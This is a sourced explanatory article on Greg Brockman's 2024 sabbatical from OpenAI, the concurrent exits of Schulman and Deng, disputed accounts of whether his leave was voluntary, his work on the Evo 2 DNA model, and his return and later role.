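# Greg Brockman's 2024 sabbatical from OpenAI and his return

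## The three leadership changes reported on 5 August 2024

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In August 2024 he began a sabbatical that he meant to last until the end of the year, but he returned in November, about seven weeks early. News of the sabbatical broke on the evening of 5 August, along with news that John Schulman, another co-founder, was moving to the rival company Anthropic and that the product executive Peter Deng had left. Much of the commentary on Brockman's leave in its first days was about all three men, so it matters how far the three cases are related.

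OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with 11 co-founders. Its stated mission is to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Brockman had been head developer at the payments company Stripe, according to Heise's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman goes on sabbatical*, and the laboratory first operated from his apartment. By 2023 he was president of the company and chairman of its board.

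Brockman lost the chairmanship on 17 November 2023, when the other directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay on as president. Within hours he wrote on X, "But based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Some 745 of about 770 employees then threatened to resign too, and within five days Altman was chief executive again and Brockman president, both without board seats. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

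Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike also left in May 2024. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman. He and Leike had run a team that worked on keeping very capable AI systems under human control.

### The evening of 5 August

The technology news site The Information first reported the changes. Citing a person with direct knowledge of the moves, its reporters wrote that Brockman was taking "an extended leave of absence", that Schulman had gone to Anthropic and that Deng had also left. Brockman had not yet posted anything. Neowin's *One of OpenAI's co-founders departs; company president is taking an extended leave* was also published before he did. Its writer could not give a reason for the leave or say how long it would last, and later added Brockman's explanation as an update.

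A rumour that Brockman had resigned was already spreading on X. At 02:03 UTC on 6 August (7.03 p.m. on 5 August in California), a user proposed a correction, preserved in the Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024). The user wrote that he had "no plans to resign" and would return after an extended vacation. The user linked to The Information's article, so the article must have been online by then.

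According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic*, Schulman announced his departure on X the same evening, and Brockman posted a few hours later. Brockman's three-sentence post began, "I'm taking a sabbatical through end of year." He called it his first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI nine years earlier, and ended with "we still have a safe AGI to build," a reference to the company's mission.

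Many articles date this post to 6 August, which is the date in UTC. California is seven hours behind UTC in summer, so anything posted there after 5 p.m. carries the next day's date in UTC and in time zones further east. Inc. Arabia's *Key Leaders Exit OpenAI Amid Organizational Shifts* embeds both Brockman's post and Schulman's with the date 6 August. Reporters who used local time dated both to Monday, 5 August.

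OpenAI confirmed the leave and its length and told TechCrunch that Brockman wanted to "relax and recharge", according to the surviving copy of the report, The Catalyst's *OpenAI co-founder Schulman leaves for Anthropic, Brockman takes extended leave*. In the first days, the open question was whether he would come back. People later argued over whether the sabbatical was entirely his own idea, given complaints about his management.

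Heise's writer took the line about a safe AGI still to build as a sign that Brockman would return. The newsletter writer Zvi was less sure in *AI #76*. Brockman seemed to him to need a break desperately, but also to be someone who would never choose one this long. He thought that people who take such breaks, especially at OpenAI, often do not return. When he gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude the full context and asked for odds, its guess was 40% to 60%. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance at 53%. Zvi found that reasonable, though he said he would bet against Brockman's return at those odds if he had to trade. He would have lost that bet when Brockman returned in November, but the near-even odds show how little outsiders could tell from the post.

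### Schulman's reasons

Schulman had been at OpenAI since its founding, and his only other job had been an internship. He led the reinforcement-learning work behind ChatGPT, in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. By 2024 he co-led post-training, the team that refines a model after its initial training for use in ChatGPT and other products. He was also head of alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. He took over that work after Leike left, and OpenAI also put him on a new safety and security committee that advised the board, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami.

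Schulman explained his move to Anthropic in a note to colleagues, which he also posted on X. He wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to "hands-on technical work", alongside people absorbed in the same topics. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research, writing that its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", and called his decision "a personal one". Altman replied warmly, recalling that Schulman had laid out much of what became OpenAI's first strategy in about 15 minutes at a Berkeley café in 2015. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that he was "very excited to be working together again".

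People seldom attack an employer in a farewell note, so it is fair to ask how far to believe Schulman's. Zvi called the explanation implausible. Schulman was a co-founder whom the leadership trusted, and he was in charge of the very research he said he wanted to do. He was better placed than almost anyone to win support for it inside OpenAI, and the company probably would not have refused him hands-on work. This objection has some merit. But Schulman ran one team, co-ran another and sat on a committee, so he may well have found that changing employers was the surest way out of management, and nothing in the note conflicts with that.

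Schulman's departure from Anthropic after about five months slightly favours the plainer reading, since such a quick exit would be harder to explain if he had gone there mainly because he judged it the safer laboratory. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, reported that he was joining the company of Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The company was later named Thinking Machines Lab, and he became its chief scientist. The LessWrong post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reproduces his statement, which praised Anthropic's research environment and cited an opportunity he had found "extremely compelling".

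### Deng's earlier exit

Peter Deng was a product executive, not a founder or researcher. He joined OpenAI in 2023 as vice-president of consumer product to lead the product, design and engineering teams behind ChatGPT, after working at Facebook, Instagram, Uber and the software company Airtable, according to 80 Level's *Former Instagram Head of Product Peter Deng Joins OpenAI*. He had left before 5 August and made no announcement that day. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that he had left "in recent months", wording that also appears in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI co-founders step back as Schulman leaves for rival Anthropic*. TechCrunch's reporter heard that he had left "some time ago". SiliconANGLE dated The Information's story about him to the previous Thursday, probably by mistake, because The Information presented all three moves as previously unreported.

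Deng became a general partner at the venture capital firm Felicis, as Senkut and Deng announced in *Peter Deng Joins Felicis as General Partner*. Felicis' *Peter Deng* still lists him in that post, with a focus on AI companies.

Two of the three events happened on the same evening, and the third was an earlier departure that The Information uncovered at the same time. The Information wrote that the moves "appear to be unrelated to one another", but that they showed a leadership that had yet to settle after the November 2023 firing. Zvi wrote that the moves might or might not be unrelated. Nobody produced evidence of a common cause. Schulman and Deng left their jobs for good, while Brockman kept his.

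### Two remaining co-founders, or three

Reports from the same week disagree on how many of OpenAI's 11 co-founders remained. Before August there were four: Altman, Brockman, Schulman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba. After Schulman left, TechCrunch and SiliconANGLE counted three. Clark, in *The AI Founder Exodus*, specified that three were "still employed" there. The South China Morning Post counted two, Altman and Zaremba, leaving out Brockman.

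Counts of the remaining founders differ over whether to include Brockman, who was on leave but still on the staff. The Observer's *OpenAI Is Rapidly Losing Senior Members to Rival Anthropic* (2024) left him out by counting "two active members" of the founding team. By late September, Fortune (2024) was counting three, one of them on sabbatical. Three is the better count for most purposes, because a reader who sees "two" without the word "active" will conclude that Brockman had left.

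### First reactions, and Musk's lawsuit

Much of the early coverage treated the news as part of a continuing exodus. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, noted speculation on social media that Altman was driving people away. She also recalled that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, had complained that he misled the board about safety processes. The theory that Altman was driving people away fits Brockman badly, because he had resigned over Altman's removal nine months earlier.

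Elon Musk, also a co-founder, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on the same day, and Inc. Arabia mentioned the suit alongside the departures without claiming a link. The suit cannot have been a response to them, because Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024) was first time-stamped 12:29 UTC, or 5.29 a.m. in California, more than twelve hours before Brockman's post. *Complaint*, by Musk's lawyers Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), named Brockman personally as a defendant and alleged promissory fraud and constructive fraud, among other claims. According to ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*, Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had "intentionally courted and deceived" him into backing a charity and had then turned it to profit. He had brought a similar suit in February and dropped it in June.

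In his new suit, Musk contended that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft should lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The Decoder (2024) reported that he wanted the court to rule on whether OpenAI's latest systems had already achieved it. Within days, other critics were citing the departures as evidence that AGI was still a long way off.

### Would senior people leave if AGI were near?

Tangermann's *Why Are OpenAI’s Most Prominent Employees Leaving?* collected the first versions of the argument that the departures suggested OpenAI was not close to AGI. The AI developer Benjamin de Kraker asked why prominent people kept leaving if OpenAI was on the verge of AGI. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI methods, wrote that the three departures "would be inconceivable if AGI or even just major profitability were close". He predicted that investors would lose confidence, that valuations would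 fall and that August 2024 would be remembered as the month the generative AI bubble burst.

Neither man spelled out the steps, but the argument needs something like these:

1. Senior people at OpenAI know better than outsiders how close the company is to AGI.
2. Anyone who knew that AGI was close would stay, for the money, the credit or the chance to influence how it turned out.
3. Senior people are leaving.
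4. So they do not believe that AGI is close, and since they are the ones who know, it probably is not.

The facts of 5 August only partly support the claim that senior people were leaving. Brockman had said he was coming back, and Tangermann acknowledged that Brockman might simply need the rest. Deng had left months earlier, and a head of consumer product is not an obvious authority on the state of research. Schulman did know the research, but he moved to a direct competitor building the same kind of system, which would be odd if he had concluded that the technology was a dead end.

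The argument's weak point, though, is its assumption that people who expect AGI soon will stay. In the same article, Tangermann raised the possibility that they were leaving because they feared what OpenAI was about to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued this later that month. He told Fortune, in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. He could not speak for each of them, but he believed they broadly shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready to handle it, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* summarised it.

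Marcus and Kokotajlo thus drew opposite conclusions from much the same kind of event. Let D be the departures and N the claim that AGI is near. How much D should change anyone's belief in N depends on the ratio P(D | N) / P(D | not N), which compares how likely the departures would be if AGI were near with how likely they would be if it were not. By calling the departures inconceivable, Marcus set the numerator at almost zero. On Kokotajlo's account it is large, at least for people who work on safety, and the ratio may even exceed one. Ordinary turnover moves the ratio towards one from either side, because people in Silicon Valley change jobs often whatever the state of the technology. Heise's writer made this point about turnover, though he still found the number of exits at OpenAI astonishing. If the ratio is near one, an outsider can learn almost nothing about AGI from the departures.

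The three changes might still tell an outsider something about OpenAI. Earlier in 2024, the essayist Gwern had described a possible future in which the company keeps shipping products while its best researchers leave for Anthropic, Sutskever's new start-up or Google, and one of those takes the lead. In that scenario, an exodus would be bad for OpenAI but wouldn't show how fast the field is moving. Schulman's move fits this scenario better than it fits Marcus's version.

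The testable part of Marcus's forecast, about OpenAI's valuation, soon proved wrong. OpenAI was valued at $86 billion in August 2024, according to Financial Times text that OODA Loop republished. By the time Brockman returned in November, investors had put in new money at a valuation of $157 billion, NBC Boston reported.

By August 2026 OpenAI had a model called Astra, which could operate ordinary desktop software at speed. In a demonstration watched by TIME journalists, 16 AI agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. Altman thought Astra's ability to produce new knowledge could bring OpenAI closer to AGI, so he still placed AGI in the future. If de Kraker's "right on the verge" meant within months, his doubt was justified, but the departures were a poor reason for it, and they were not a sign that progress was about to stall.

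## Whether Brockman chose to take leave

Brockman said in August that he was taking his first rest in nine years. On 27 September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had complained about how he managed people, and that the leave resulted from a conversation between him and Altman. Both explanations may well be true. How much choice Brockman had is less clear, because most of the people who spoke about it were anonymous and nearly all had something at stake.

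### The reports of autumn 2024

The Journal published its article two days after Murati, the chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving OpenAI. Other outlets' summaries of the article differ on who decided that Brockman should take leave. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Insane Week*, Altman and Brockman agreed on it after staff urged Altman to rein Brockman in because he was demoralising employees. In Fortune's *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) wrote that, according to the Journal, Altman met Brockman and told him to take time off.

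The institute's summary is probably closer to what the Journal wrote, because it gives the complaints and the agreement together. Fortune reduced the Journal's account to one sentence and put it straight after a blunter claim from a source of its own.

That source said Brockman was "voluntold" to take a sabbatical, a joking blend of "volunteered" and "told" for a request that nobody is expected to refuse. Only one person said this, and Kahn and colleagues did not say whether that person had heard it from Brockman, Altman or office gossip. They had interviewed current and former employees and others familiar with the company, all of whom asked for anonymity because they feared breaching nondisclosure clauses. That fear doesn't discredit the source, but the anonymity prevents readers from knowing whether the source had clashed with Brockman.

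An OpenAI spokesperson, also unnamed, disputed this, telling Fortune that the decision was entirely Brockman's own and that he would return at the end of the year. The company had good reason to say so. Murati and two senior research executives had resigned on the same day the week before, and OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion from investors, who would not have welcomed news that the president had been sent away too. The spokesperson also objected in general terms to many of the article's characterisations, but the article contains no specific denial of what staff said about Brockman's conduct.

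### What colleagues complained about

According to people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues, Brockman was president but had no fixed portfolio, and he threw himself into a variety of projects, sometimes uninvited and at the last minute. He worked very long hours and pushed others to keep up, sometimes messaging them in the middle of the night. This angered people on the technical teams, and Murati often had to restrain him or soothe them. In reply, her spokesperson did not deny the conflicts, but said that managing staff conflicts is a normal part of a senior executive's job and had nothing to do with her resignation.

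Murati had more reason than most to mind when Brockman joined a project late. The technical teams reported to her, so their members then had to satisfy two bosses, one of them a co-founder close to Altman. OpenAI's growth, from fewer than 800 employees in November 2023 to almost 1,800 by October 2024, probably made the problem worse. A founder can join any project in a small laboratory and do little harm, but in a company of that size he can upset managers and disrupt launch dates.

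The same habits had helped Brockman earlier in his career. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he recalled how a team at Stripe went without sleep to connect the company to the credit card networks in 24 hours. They had expected the work to take nine months, and missing the deadline by a day would have delayed them by another month. When ChatGPT's first users overwhelmed OpenAI's servers in late 2022, OpenAI fixed the problem partly with more efficient code for running the model, which he or colleagues in research had already written.

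Those are his own stories, but others also rated his abilities highly. The Information reported in autumn 2024 that he was known as one of OpenAI's most skilled technologists and had close relationships with important customers. His work could improve a project's software even if an engineer on it resented his arrival.

### The complaints of 2023

Keach Hagey, a Journal reporter, described earlier friction in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), Murati told the board that Altman's management style had caused years of dysfunction, and that Brockman bypassed her authority by going directly to Altman. This complaint comes from a named person, who made it well before anyone was discussing a sabbatical. It is also a complaint about Altman, who could have sent Brockman back to her. Murati had a personal interest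 in the matter, since her own authority was at stake and the board made her interim chief executive when it fired Altman.

Sutskever had been a friend of both Altman and Brockman and had officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019, according to Feedbagel's *Internal Doubts and Governance Concerns About Sam Altman's Leadership at OpenAI*, a digest of a magazine investigation. By autumn 2023 he and other directors were secretly discussing whether the two were fit to run the company. He compiled a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors, and drafted a similar one criticising Brockman. Questioned under oath on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he had sent both memos to the board (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

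Musk's lawyers protested that day that they had never received the Brockman memo, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. On 31 October a federal judge upheld an order requiring Sutskever to hand it over. She noted that the board had reviewed it before firing Altman, MLex (2025) reported. So the directors had a written case against Brockman about nine months before his sabbatical, though it may not have contained the same complaints that staff later made to Fortune.

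The directors do not seem to have found the memo damning. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, four of the six voted against both men on a video call on 16 November, but they still meant to keep Brockman as president.

Sutskever's evidence looked weaker once OpenAI's lawyer questioned him. She asked about the Altman memo's claim that Brockman "was essentially fired from Stripe". Sutskever answered that Murati had told him this and he had fully believed her. It "didn't occur" to him to check with Brockman. Most or all of the memo's screenshots had also come from Murati. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters, and that secondhand knowledge should be investigated further.

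Brockman tells the Stripe story differently. He told Stratechery that by 2015 he thought the company would succeed with or without him, and that he wanted to start something new. Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, suggested he talk to Altman, partly hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. Brockman obviously prefers this version, but it is a firsthand account that Collison could contradict, so it deserves more weight than an unchecked remark that Murati passed on.

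The Altman memo also mentioned an older dispute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the conditions were fair, Sutskever said he did not know them precisely, but his overall sense was that they were not fair and Altman should have refused outright. Amodei wanted control of the research himself, so his demand is poor evidence that Brockman was a bad manager, though it does show that conflict around Brockman went back years.

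Sutskever had some reason to go easy on OpenAI in 2025. He still had a financial interest in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He also knew little firsthand about the sabbatical. He had left OpenAI before it began, and by his rough estimate he last spoke to Brockman in the summer of 2024.

When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in spring 2026, Murati testified by video. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported that she affirmed that Altman had set executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief, though she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also examines Musk and Altman as managers. Brockman testified as well, and he had a good deal to lose because Musk wanted him removed along with Altman. Murati's testimony supports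 her earlier complaint about Altman but does not help explain what happened between Altman and Brockman in the summer of 2024.

Much of the case against Brockman leads back to Murati. She complained to the board about him, gave Sutskever the Stripe story, and settled the disputes that Fortune's sources described. The evidence from 2023 and the press reports from 2024 may therefore be less independent of each other than they look. But she was probably not the only person with a grievance, since the Journal reported that staff had appealed to Altman themselves.

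### A leave that Altman suggested and Brockman accepted

Altman could have suggested a leave that Brockman was glad to take. If Altman, tired of hearing complaints, told Brockman he ought to take the rest of the year off, and Brockman agreed because he had not had a proper break since 2015, then Brockman's post would be accurate. So would a report that the two men had agreed on a leave. OpenAI could say, a little legalistically, that the decision was Brockman's own. The Fortune paraphrase would also be fair, since people often tell a friend to take time off without meaning it as an order. Only "voluntold" would be wrong, because it implies that Brockman could not really have said no.

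The complaints also make his stated reason more believable. Kahn and colleagues called him "a notorious workaholic", and if he was messaging staff at all hours, he was presumably not getting much rest. Overwork could easily have caused both exhaustion and friction with colleagues.

It is less clear whether Brockman could have refused. Altman was his boss and sat on the board, while Brockman had neither a board seat nor a department that depended on him. But forcing out the man who had resigned over Altman's firing would have alarmed the staff who had backed them both and made Altman look ungrateful. Altman therefore had a reason to prefer a sabbatical with a return date over anything harsher. A soft arrangement would also be in character for Altman, if Sutskever was right that Altman had avoided giving Amodei a plain answer.

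Most likely, Altman suggested the leave because of the complaints and Brockman agreed. Brockman may have had no real choice, but the evidence for that is one word used by an anonymous person, which a company spokesperson contradicted.

Brockman left this unclear in September 2026, when Stratechery's interviewer asked what had happened in November 2023 and whether the sabbatical was linked to it. He replied that 2023 had exposed "interpersonal tensions" which the company had not dealt with early enough, and that things get rougher when people put off "the hard conversation". He offered to go into more detail, but the interviewer moved on to the success of ChatGPT. Later he said that a couple of years earlier OpenAI had "a lot of management debt", meaning management problems it had let build up, but he did not say whose they were.

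This answer is too ambiguous to treat as an admission that Altman sent him away. The interviewer's question also covered the firing, and the answer fits that part reasonably well. Still, if tiredness had been the only reason for the leave, Brockman could easily have said so again.

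## The months away and the return in November 2024

Brockman spent part of his leave doing engineering work on an AI model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. Murati, whose complaints about him went back at least to 2023, left OpenAI while he was away. By the time he returned, Altman was overseeing the technical teams himself, and investors valued the company at almost twice what they had in February.

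### OpenAI without its president

On 12 September 2024, less than six weeks into the sabbatical, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It was probably the company's most important research release of the year. The technical teams could evidently ship a major model without Brockman, though they must have done most of the work on it before he left. Some staff thought OpenAI had released it too early, according to the Fortune article by Kahn and colleagues that also reported the "voluntold" claim.

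Murati resigned on 25 September, having told Altman only that morning. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced their departures the same day. In a note to staff, Altman described the exits as amicable and uncoordinated, according to *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI* (Hetzner, 2024). He admitted that he could not "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt", and called leading OpenAI's teams "relentless" and "all-consuming". The three could have decided independently and only announced it together, though the timing looks coordinated.

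The Information reported that Altman then took direct oversight of the technical teams. Murati's departure removed one source of friction for Brockman, since she was the executive who had most often had to restrain him. But if he went back to joining projects uninvited, he would now be interfering with teams that Altman ran, and Altman could no longer leave it to Murati to calm people down.

Investors continued to back OpenAI after the resignations. In early October it closed a funding round at a valuation of $157 billion, 83% above the $86 billion of February. Marcus, who had predicted in August that valuations would fall, had called a $150 billion valuation "absolutely insane" on the day Murati resigned. He thought investors should be asking what was going on at the company. OpenAI was also planning to end its non-profit parent's control, and Bloomberg had reported that Altman might receive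 a 7% stake in the new entity.

OpenAI recruited two senior people in October, according to Business Insider's *Greg Brockman, a key Sam Altman ally, returns to OpenAI* (2024). Scott Schools, formerly of Uber, became its first chief compliance officer, and Aaron Chatterji, a business professor who had worked in the Biden administration, became chief economist. Neither filled the jobs that Murati and McGrew had left. In early November Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, also announced that she was leaving, after seven years at the company.

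### Brockman's work on Evo 2

In his August post, Brockman had said he was going to relax. He also worked on Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto. Patrick Collison, Brockman's former boss at Stripe, co-founded Arc, which may be how Brockman came to the project. When Arc announced the model in February 2025, it wrote that he had "spent part of a sabbatical" on one of the main technical problems (Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025)).

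Arc gave no dates for this sabbatical, but it was almost certainly the 2024 one. Brockman had called that leave his first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI, and it ended three months before Arc's announcement. Another clue is that the companion paper on the model's design, *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), lists Brockman as an independent researcher, with a footnote giving OpenAI as his current address. Scientists usually use such a footnote to show that an author did the work before starting or returning to a job elsewhere.

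Evo 2 learns to predict the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical "letters" of DNA, much as the language model behind a chatbot learns to predict the next fragment of a word. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. In tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, it distinguished harmless mutations from potentially dangerous ones with over 90% accuracy.

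The model can also write new DNA. Arc's researchers later used it to design viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs tested reproduced and inhibited their target bacteria, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). For safety, the developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data.

Brockman worked on the problem of processing long sequences. Distant parts of a genome can affect one another, so the developers wanted a model that could take in up to a million nucleotides at once. Most language models use the Transformer design, whose attention mechanism compares every position in a sequence with the others, so the computation required grows with the square of the length. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* gives the example of a million-letter sequence, which takes 100 times as much computation as one a tenth as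 long.

The team's solution was a design called StripedHyena 2, which replaces most of the attention with convolutions. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of the current input and earlier ones:

y_t = h_0·x_t + h_1·x_(t−1) + h_2·x_(t−2) + …

Here x_t is the input at position t, y_t is the output at that position, and h is a filter whose weights the model learns. If the filter has seven weights, each output takes seven multiplications, however long the sequence is. A sequence of a million nucleotides then takes about 7 million multiplications in each of the model's parallel channels, whereas attention would take about half a trillion comparisons.

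A filter that short can't detect anything more than a few letters back. StripedHyena 2 therefore alternates filters of about seven positions with filters of 128 and others that span the whole sequence, and it keeps a few attention layers for looking up particular items far away. To find a good mixture, Ku and colleagues trained several mid-sized models on 400 billion nucleotides each and compared their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next letter in which lower is better. Random guessing among the four letters would score 4. The attention-only model scored 3.09, and the one with all three kinds of filter scored 2.83. At full size, the new design also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than a well-optimised Transformer.

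The published record doesn't show that Brockman invented this design. He is listed tenth of 16 on the companion paper, where three others share first place. On the main paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026), he is sixth out of several dozen. That position is less impressive than it looks, because the first five names are in alphabetical order and his name starts a second alphabetical run of 15. He was probably one of a fairly large second group of contributors.

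Still, the work was demanding in a way that suited him. At OpenAI he had often worked on making large models run efficiently on the available chips, and at Arc he could do this as one of many engineers rather than as president.

### Doubts about his return

Brockman's break had led people to speculate that he might not return, even though he had said he would. He would have had little trouble finding something else to do. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had already raised $1 billion, and Murati was in talks to raise money for her own start-up.

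By October, OpenAI's senior leaders expected Brockman back "in the next month or so", according to two articles in The Information, the first published about two months into his sabbatical. Weeks earlier, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Fortune that he would return at the end of the year. Either the plan had changed or the spokesperson was repeating the public version of it. Brockman returned in November, as the leaders had expected.

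Brockman may have changed his plan because Murati resigned. OpenAI then needed senior technical people, and he no longer had to fit in with her. None of the reporters who covered his return gave this as the reason, however, and he may have had enough of being away.

In the first of the two articles, *Can Greg Brockman Find a Future Back at OpenAI?*, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati wrote that he would face a new test, "whether he can coexist with Altman". Brockman was a loyal friend who had resigned within hours of Altman's firing. But Altman had consolidated his power since August and was now running the teams in which Brockman was most likely to want to work. Brockman's habit of turning up unannounced in Altman's projects could cause friction between them. The concern was reasonable, but it was a forecast, since the two had not yet tried the new arrangement.

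### On stage in Seoul

On 4 November, eight days before his leave ended, Brockman appeared at the SK AI Summit in Seoul. SK Group, a South Korean conglomerate whose businesses include the memory-chip maker SK hynix, hosted the event. The chief executives of Microsoft and Nvidia took part by video, but Brockman came in person for a live discussion on the future of AI. In its press release, SK Group (2024) called him "Chairman and President of OpenAI". He had lost the chairmanship almost a year earlier, so the organisers may have used an old biography.

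When the moderator asked whether AI would soon surpass human intelligence, Brockman said yes, if one was thinking of AGI. He expected AI to make industry 10 to 20 times as productive, where others might expect two or three times. The Asia Business Daily's *Greg Brockman, OpenAI Chairman* (2024) reported that he accepted that AI would replace some workers but thought it would also allow people to start more companies. He imagined a time when people could live on a universal income and work only on what they cared about.

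Neither the newspaper nor SK Group mentioned that he was on leave. Brockman may have accepted the invitation long before, so the appearance does not prove that he had already gone back to work. But he spoke as OpenAI's president at an event full of the company's partners and suppliers, which would have been strange for someone about to leave for good.

### The post and the memo of 12 November

Brockman returned on Tuesday 12 November. He wrote on X, "longest vacation of my life complete," and said he was "back to building @OpenAI" (Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns to ChatGPT maker* (2024)). He had been away for 99 days, counting from his announcement on 5 August. With 49 days left in the year, he had taken about two-thirds of his planned leave.

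He also sent a memo to staff that day. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Co-Founder Returns to Startup After Monthslong Leave* (2024), he wrote that he and Altman had been working on a new role for him, in which he would focus on "significant technical challenges". Bloomberg's source was one person who spoke anonymously. OpenAI confirmed that Brockman was back but did not publicly describe the role. Reuters and Business Insider repeated the detail and credited Bloomberg, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

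Still, there is little reason to doubt the memo. Hundreds of employees would have received it, and any of them could have contradicted a false report. The plan also made sense for both men. A technical role would use Brockman's skills and, if Altman defined it clearly enough, give him less reason to get involved in other people's projects. The memo's wording also suggests that he and Altman had been discussing his job before he came back, though it doesn't indicate for how long.

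Heise's *Greg Brockman returns to the helm of OpenAI* mentioned speculation that his return meant OpenAI was a step closer to AGI. This is the reverse of Marcus's argument from August, and it is no stronger. Brockman had said from the start that he would come back, so outsiders could infer almost nothing from it about the state of the research. The article suggested that his return was more likely a sign that the exodus of OpenAI's leaders was ending. That conclusion was also premature, since Weng had announced her departure only the week before.

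### Was he still president?

Reporters disagreed about what title he returned with. CNBC's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three months of leave* said he was returning "as president". Business Insider described him as "formerly OpenAI's president" and said he was taking on a new role. Heise's headline put him back at "the helm", although Altman led the company, and its article said his future role was unclear.

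CNBC was right about the title. Hetzner in September and The Information in October called Brockman OpenAI's president while he was away, and Stratechery's interviewer still used the title in 2026. Bloomberg wrote that he had taken leave "from his role as president", which is easy to misread as saying he had given up the role. Business Insider's writer probably made that mistake or assumed that a new role meant a new title.

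But heise's writer was right that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew what Brockman would be doing. His title of president didn't make this clear, since he had also held it before the sabbatical without a fixed area of responsibility. The memo didn't name a team he would lead or a project he would take over.

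## Brockman's role from 2025 to late 2026

In his November 2024 memo, Brockman told staff he would focus on technical problems, and for more than a year he mostly did. Between April and August 2026, he took over OpenAI's products, while several executives who might have shared the work left. By the end of that summer, he was running most of the company day to day.

### Computing power and code in 2025

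In July 2026 Brockman told reporters that he had been "very focused" the year before on "the compute side and on the model execution side", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. OpenAI needs compute, or computing power, to train its models and run them for users. To get more, it announced Stargate, a programme of giant data centres, with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025. That autumn it also agreed large chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and all three announcements quote Brockman.

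It is less clear how much managing this involved. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi that The Information updated in November 2025, describes Brockman as reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. OpenAI then had more than 3,000 employees. The March 2026 version, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, repeats the description word for word, so the description may have been out of date by then.

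Both descriptions can be true if other people ran the building programme. Chris Malone, the head of data centres, once reported directly to Brockman, according to Сизов's *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's coverage. Three other executives ran Stargate until they left for Meta, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Brockman probably supervised a few senior people and spent the rest of his time on engineering. That is a small management job for a company president, but Сизов also noted that Brockman had lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive.

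OpenAI was also designing its own chip, called Jalapeño. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that OpenAI had been advising chip-makers since 2017 and that some had ignored the advice, so having its own programme was "very freeing". The interviewer asked whether it was wise to publicise the chip before OpenAI could make it in volume, while it still needed other suppliers. Brockman replied that Nvidia remained its preferred partner and that OpenAI could not build its training computers without it. OpenAI had just trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, more than it had ever used for one model.

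### From infrastructure to products, April to July 2026

Fidji Simo, previously chief executive of Instacart, joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its applications business. Her title later became chief executive of AGI deployment, and she ranked second to Altman. In April 2026 she went on medical leave, expecting to be away for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reported that Brockman took over the product organisation in her absence.

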